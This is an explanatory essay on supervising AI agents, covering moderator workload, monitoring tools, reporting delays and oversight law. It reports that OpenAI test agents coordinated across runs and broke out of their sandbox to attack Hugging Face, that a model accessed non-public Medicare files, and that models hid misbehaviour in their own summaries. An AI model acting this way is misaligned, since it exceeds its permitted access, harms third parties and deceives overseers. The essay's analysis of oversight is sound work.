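In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what supervisors notice when an agent uses deceptive websites. They built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each contained one *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates users, such as a data-sharing box that is already ticked.

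Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight done by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They supervised by watching recordings, and could pause a recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the task to show disagreement. Nobody told them the study was about dark patterns.

Supervisors avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. (The text of the paper reports improvements on 14 of the 16, but both groups avoided four of those every time.) Across all the patterns, avoidance averaged 85 per cent with supervision and 72 per cent for people working alone. The table shows the five patterns that supervisors avoided least often.

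| Dark pattern | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Apparently compulsory registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided the other 11 patterns by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation on these five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, people did well mainly where the agent needed no help. Where it asked them to decide, they avoided the trick only 54 per cent of the time on average. That was still better than the 33 per cent they managed on these patterns without the agent, perhaps because its question made them look again.

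Supervisors also noticed less, reporting no dark pattern in 66 per cent of tasks, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to *attentional tunnelling*, in which people looked at what the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Others avoided dark patterns without recognising them, by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected.

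The screen made supervision harder. It showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants said they kept switching between them and often missed an action. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the page which parts the agent has read and which options it considered. A moderator's screen could mark an agent's trace in the same way, so that the moderator would notice if, for example, the agent had not read the refund policy.

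Only about 11 people attempted each task in each condition, so one person could move a result by nine percentage points. The participants were ordinary users watching videos with invented personal details, and they could not take control. Trained moderators might do better, but they would also have to watch more than one agent.

### Timing, power and repair

Even an attentive supervisor can intervene too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that real-time oversight is difficult when agents work faster than people, and that switching an agent off or reversing its actions may not undo the harm. Many companies limit this risk by keeping runs short. Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 86 deployed systems and found that 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Longer runs would raise neglect time and therefore fan-out, but would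 give the moderator more to check and possibly repair.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents for clear descriptions of controls. Thirty-seven clearly described how the system recorded an agent's actions. Only six clearly described where a person could stop an action before it took effect, and two described how to recover afterwards. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and companies may have controls that they do not publish. Still, buyers should ask which actions a person reading the activity log can stop.

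A moderator may also lack the authority to act. At OpenAI, some employees reportedly urged that the Tumbler Ridge account be referred, but the decision was not theirs. If moderators could act in only 80 per cent of cases, the 43 per cent in the earlier calculation would fall to 34 per cent. Intervening can also fail to help, as when Alibaba's workers took over from the AI after customers had become frustrated.

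### Moderators' working conditions

A safety moderator may spend a shift reading suicide plans, threats and accounts of abuse. Software can blur an image until the moderator chooses to look at it, but a moderator has to read a suicidal message to judge it. A label warning what a case contains at least lets moderators prepare themselves, or decline a case that is too close to something in their own lives. The console should let them decline such cases without lowering their performance scores.

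Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors to protect their attention and training them to recognise fatigue, but they did not test either measure. Mackworth's experiments support using breaks to restore detection, but do not show whether breaks, rotation or counselling reduce the distress of reading about abuse. A moderator could return from a half-hour break more alert but just as upset. Companies that introduce rotation should therefore measure moderators' health separately from their error rates. They should also let moderators finish a case before rotating them.

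Pay can also undermine careful review. Suppose a contractor pays 50 pence per alert. A moderator who spends five minutes on each earns £6 an hour, while one who skims each in a minute earns £30. The skimmer will usually be right, because most alerts are false. Pay by volume may also have discouraged Alibaba's workers after a takeover. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, and the company can still count cases to plan staffing.

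Moderators can also lose skills they no longer practise. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared to intervene when they must as a system takes over more of the work.

The evidence for lasting harm from AI is still preliminary. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but this does not show that moderators who use AI make worse decisions. Having moderators handle some conversations without AI each week seems an easy precaution, and it would show managers whether the moderators' skills were declining.

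### Leaving routine review to software

One possible answer to these problems is to have software take over routine review, since it does not get bored or upset and can read every conversation. Suppose a second model rereads the 5,090 daily alerts from the queue example. It dismisses 90 per cent of the 5,000 false alerts, but also nine of the 90 real ones. Moderators then receive 581 alerts, which take about 48 hours to review instead of 424.

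Moderators might even find more emergencies after filtering. If they missed 30 per cent of the real alerts in the full queue, they would find 63. To find more than that in the filtered queue, they would have to miss fewer than 22 per cent of the 81 real alerts that remain. That is plausible, because real cases would make up 14 per cent of their alerts instead of 1.8 per cent.

Filtering also makes the work more distressing. At five minutes an alert, a moderator reviews 96 in an eight-hour shift, and filtering raises the number of urgent ones from fewer than two to about 13. The hard cases would probably also take longer than five minutes, so the company should not cut staff in proportion to the drop in alerts.

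Moderators would no longer see the 4,509 alerts that the software dismissed. Nine of these are real, or about one in 500. If moderators checked a random 100 a day, a real one would appear roughly every five days, so rarely that they might well miss it. Test emergencies would help here too.

Moderators would also see fewer ordinary conversations, and so have less sense of what is normal. A novelist's violent chapter looks more suspicious to someone who reads only threats. They could also miss new kinds of harm, because the software may dismiss anything unlike the cases it was trained on. If it shares a weakness with the original detector, running both adds little protection against that weakness.

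Mitchell and colleagues warn that weak oversight can become part of an AI's training. If a company trains the filter on its moderators' decisions, an emergency that a tired moderator dismissed becomes an example of what to dismiss. Experienced staff should recheck a sample of those decisions before the company uses them for training.

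## Why moderation tools can lag behind the models

A company can filter its alerts well and still learn of a serious harm weeks late. Such delays suggest that the tools for supervising AI lag behind the models, but this claim is hard to test because "lag" can mean at least four different problems.

### Four meanings of lag

| Problem | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The tool does not exist. | Moderators need to stop a single agent, and no product or internal system lets them. |
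| The tool exists, but the company has not deployed it where the harm happens. | The company uses the tool on one service and not another, and the tool flags the event when engineers run it on the old records. |
| The tool is running but cannot handle the volume or length of the work. | A growing share of alerts pass their time limits unread, or the tool misses more harms in long records than in short ones. |
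| The tool works, but the organisation fails to act. | Dated records show that somebody saw the problem in time and that nobody with authority did anything. |

These problems need different remedies. A faster detector won't help if investigators want to call the police and a manager refuses. A company that has a good monitor but doesn't use it on its test systems needs to turn it on there, which is much easier than inventing a new one.

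"Lag" also implies a comparison over time. The simplest measure is how long a person takes to understand that a harmful event has happened, but the consequences can get worse even if that time stays the same. Suppose a shop always takes a week to notice a faulty refund agent. If next year's agents handle ten times as many refunds, the shop will have ten times as many mistakes to reverse.

### Controls that already exist

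Google Cloud, Salesforce, Cresta and several smaller companies sell customer-service software that lets a supervisor watch an AI's conversations and bring in a person. ROOST gives away a review console.

The situation is less clear for general-purpose agents that browse the web, edit files or run business processes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

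On some business platforms, moderators can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If a shop runs 200 agents and one is paying refunds twice, the moderator can stop it only by cutting off the customers of the other 199. Many moderators would hesitate, and the duplicate refunds would continue in the meantime.

Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions and the model's reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Five had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. That last figure probably concerns how much people use an agent, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone would notice the agent doing harm.

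Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, so they may have missed working controls that are undocumented. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Developers may also have added controls since. The AI Agent Index website still presents the 2025 edition as its updated one, although these products can change a lot in a year.

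Many documents mention human intervention without explaining how it works. Of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, seven clearly described escalation and another 43 described it only partially. A buyer might read that an agent "escalates to a human" without learning what triggers this, who receives the case or whether the agent stops in the meantime. One researcher did the main coding of the documents, and another researcher might have judged differently which descriptions were clear and which were partial.

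Moderation tools are therefore missing for only some agents. Two incidents in 2026 show what can go wrong at a company that has plenty of them.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
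|---|---|
| 25 May | OpenAI discovers that agents in separate training runs have been exchanging messages. |
| Early July | Agents cause an outage in an internal system. OpenAI takes the system offline and rebuilds it. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | The breach becomes public. |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents. |

Financial Express gives the May date in a list of incidents that OpenAI later disclosed. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began, when the breach was already public. By then, eight weeks had passed since OpenAI discovered the messages.

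A tool that could have helped was apparently not running. In its technical report, OpenAI says it had disabled certain safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities, and concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. But OpenAI reached that conclusion when it already knew what had happened, and detection would have helped only if someone had been ready to respond.

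The reason for disabling safeguards during a test applies mainly to those that block actions. If a filter keeps stopping the model, testers can't see how far it would have got. A monitor that silently alerts a person would barely affect the measurement, so a company can run one even in a test that requires removing every other safeguard.

Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, reports that staff also noticed early warning signs in May and that those who dealt with the July outage did not know what it meant. Rebuilding the system helped for only a few days. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, the agents were exchanging messages again on 8 July.

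The engineers repaired the broken system, as engineers normally do in an outage. Someone who also knew about the messages in May might have asked what the agents were trying to do. How a problem is first labeled tends to determine who works on it, and even after the attack, the label was too narrow. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it initially understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks.

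OpenAI now plans to centralise its response to incidents and to monitor its models' written reasoning. Centralising would help with the failure to connect the May and July reports, provided that one person can see both. The monitoring would help only if OpenAI keeps it on during tests like this one.

### The Medicare files

The second incident began earlier but came to light later. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research task about spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. During the task, the model opened non-public files on a statistics site belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's review, the model did not access any individual's records. The company's account also includes three other Australian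 public bodies, though one of them probably lost nothing beyond what was already public.

The fullest timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises them.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to OpenAI's knowledge of it | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | About 8 weeks |
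| From OpenAI's knowledge to its email to the government | 12 August to 10 September | About 4 weeks |
| From the email to its first reader | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the first reader to taking the site offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| From taking the site offline to telling the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

Nearly two-thirds of the 84 days between the event and the email passed before OpenAI knew about the event. The company found the activity only when it searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. Since OpenAI could search these records once it had a reason to, this again looks more like a failure to deploy a tool than the lack of one, although searching for a known kind of incident is easier than spotting the first one.

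Anthropic's head of safeguards told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company had done a similar review of hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such breaches of Australian government sites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*.

The delay over the next four weeks was a failure of decision-making. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. This makes some sense, because a vague warning can waste recipients' time. But the extra weeks did not produce a complete account. According to the email of 10 September, the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, OpenAI listed credentials among the things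 the model had retrieved.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

The government caused some of the delay itself. OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Officials initially marked the incident as low impact. These are ordinary queue problems, and a phone call to a named official would have avoided the first. A warning to an outside body, like a handoff, is complete only when someone who can act on it has received it.

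OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring to its training and tests, with alarms for unauthorised contact with the internet. The News International reports that this helped the company tell New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. One case is weak evidence, and if the 48 hours began when OpenAI found the problem, the figure leaves out the time before discovery, which was the longest stage in the Medicare case.

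Published dates rarely let outsiders measure how long a company takes to discover a problem. On 16 September OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, under a new policy for disclosing such cases. Financial Express lists when OpenAI discovered each case, from 16 April to 9 August, so between 38 and 153 days passed before publication. It does not list when each event happened. A company that wants outsiders to judge its monitoring should publish the dates of both the event and its discovery.

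Even with complete dates, an average detection time calculated today would make monitoring look faster than it is, because it would leave out cases that haven't been found yet. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and anything it has yet to find has already gone unnoticed for longer than many of the cases it has disclosed.

### Use, length and speed

One proposed cause of lag is that use grows faster than staff. More conversations produce more alerts, and training a moderator takes longer than adding a server. But a larger team sharing one queue can keep waits shorter with the same workload per moderator. In the queue example, alerts waited 25 minutes on average for a single moderator. With ten times as many alerts and ten moderators, the average wait would be about 1.5 minutes, or about 6 minutes with nine moderators. With eight, the queue would keep growing, because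 the alerts create enough work for 8.3 moderators.

So staff can grow only slightly more slowly than alerts. Alerts, though, can grow more slowly than use. If a new detector sends 48 per cent fewer items to review, as OpenAI reported for its image classifier, use could nearly double without adding to moderators' work. Staffing is a plausible but untested explanation for the lag. To show that it is the cause, a company would have to publish its numbers of alerts and moderators over time, and the share of alerts that exceeded their time limits.

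There is better evidence that the material to be reviewed together has grown beyond a single message or conversation. In the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack. Shivam takes these figures from OpenAI's report and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. At 30 seconds an item, one person would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour shifts, to read the exchange.

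In a sample of 30 agent traces that METR studied, nine of the agents had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, sometimes through other agents. A moderator who read only one of those nine traces, however carefully, would have seen an agent following an instruction, with little sign of the plan behind it.

AI companies are also starting to use large groups of agents in their ordinary work. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. With the fan-out of five from the shop example, supervising them would take 6,000 people on duty. Agents that write code probably need help less often than agents that talk to customers, but even a fan-out of 100 would require 300 supervisors at all hours.

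Reviewers don't have to read everything if the rule is simple enough. An agent in a sealed test should never reach an outside website, so a single connection justifies an alert however long the trace is. OpenAI's new alarms appear to use rules of this kind. Such rules work less well when each step looks acceptable. Financial Express describes a model that correctly answered a question about large lakes but, when asked for a citation, uploaded its own file to the internet so that it would have something to cite. A reviewer who checked only the answer would have missed the upload.

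Summaries can make a long trace quicker to review, but an agent may not summarise its own trace reliably. OpenAI disclosed that during the training of its GPT-5.6 models, several instances put instructions in their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. In August it found another unreleased model inserting unrelated instructions, and identified 27 affected summaries. These cases came from training and research, so they do not show how often a released model does the same. They are still a good reason to have a separate model summarise the trace for the moderator and to keep the trace itself one click away.

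Speed is a more limited explanation. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs covering 9 to 13 July, and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If all the actions fell within those 60 hours, they averaged about one every 12 seconds, which is too fast for a moderator to approve them one at a time.

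But an alarm in the first hour would have given moderators more than two days to shut the agents down, and they could have read the log afterwards. The agents' speed also doesn't explain why OpenAI took another week to trace the attack, or eight weeks to find the Medicare incident. Speed matters most when an agent can do the harm before anyone can respond to an alert. The Medicare access took roughly an hour, before dawn in Australia. For harms that quick, software has to hold the action until someone approves it.

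### Money and privacy

Companies may also neglect safety tools because these tools earn less than new features. Many companies sell customer-service consoles because buyers expect the consoles to help them keep customers, but a tool that keeps a test agent off a stranger's website mostly protects people who pay the company nothing. This probably helps explain why a non-profit publishes the best-documented console for safety moderators.

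This evidence is weaker than it looks, because large AI companies build their own tools and seldom describe them. Safety failures are also expensive. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, and in September Sam Altman said the company would not go public this year because the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". But these costs come after the harm, and a manager setting a budget a year earlier could easily have underestimated them.

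A better test would compare release dates. If a company launches an agent in March but doesn't give its moderators a way to stop a single run until November, its tools lagged by eight months. If it always releases agents and their moderation tools together, the financial explanation looks weak, at least for that company.

Privacy is another proposed cause, since moderators cannot act on conversations they are not allowed to read. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, users' content and passwords to developers and auditors who do not need them. They recommend separate views of the same record for different purposes. Staged access to conversations could protect chatbot users in a similar way.

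Privacy cannot explain the two OpenAI incidents, however, because the agents were working in the company's own tests and there were no customer conversations to protect. Nor does privacy explain Tumbler Ridge, where reviewers had read enough to ban the account. It may well cause delays elsewhere, such as when patients using a health chatbot have not agreed to let anyone read their chats. Showing this would require cases in which a moderator asked for access, did not get it in time, and could have prevented harm with it.

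Business software has a different access problem. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company that builds an agent on someone else's platform cannot inspect the underlying model, and the platform cannot anticipate everything its customers will use the agent for. If a shop's agent starts cancelling orders, the shop sees the cancellations, but the platform may hold the only record of why they happened. A contract specifying which company receives the alert, and how soon the other must hand over its records, would help more than a better interface for either one.

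### What the law requires

The last proposed cause is that the law sets few deadlines. The best-known legal duty of human oversight, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

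Those duties cover much of what a supervisor needs to prevent harm, including the power to act, but companies do not have to meet them yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days before then and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The 2027 date applies to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and the 2028 date to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

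Article 14 also leaves large gaps for moderators of conversational AI. A general chatbot or a shop's refund agent will usually fall outside the high-risk category it covers. Where the article applies, it sets no limit on how long an alert may wait or how many agents one person may supervise, so a company could provide a good stop button but have one person watch a thousand agents.

California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, which can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for customer service. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the protocol must direct them to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours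 that they should take a break and that it is not human.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they directed users to crisis services. None of this requires a person to read a conversation. An operator whose chatbot automatically displays a hotline number can comply without employing clinicians like those who phoned Sona's users. This makes compliance affordable for small companies, but the annual count will not show whether anyone helped the referred users.

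Neither law would have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner. Kwon described the company's practice as a standard for its own "voluntary actions", and OpenAI now supports mandatory disclosure. The Australian government is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify the government within 72 hours of discovering the incident, its email would have arrived by about 15 August instead of 10 September. That would still have been 58 days after the event, because the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI discovered it. Such a rule can even give a company a reason to look less often, since it does not have to report incidents it has not found. To shorten the first eight weeks, lawmakers would have to require companies to monitor their agents during tests as well as after release, and to keep records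 that let an inspector check whether they did.
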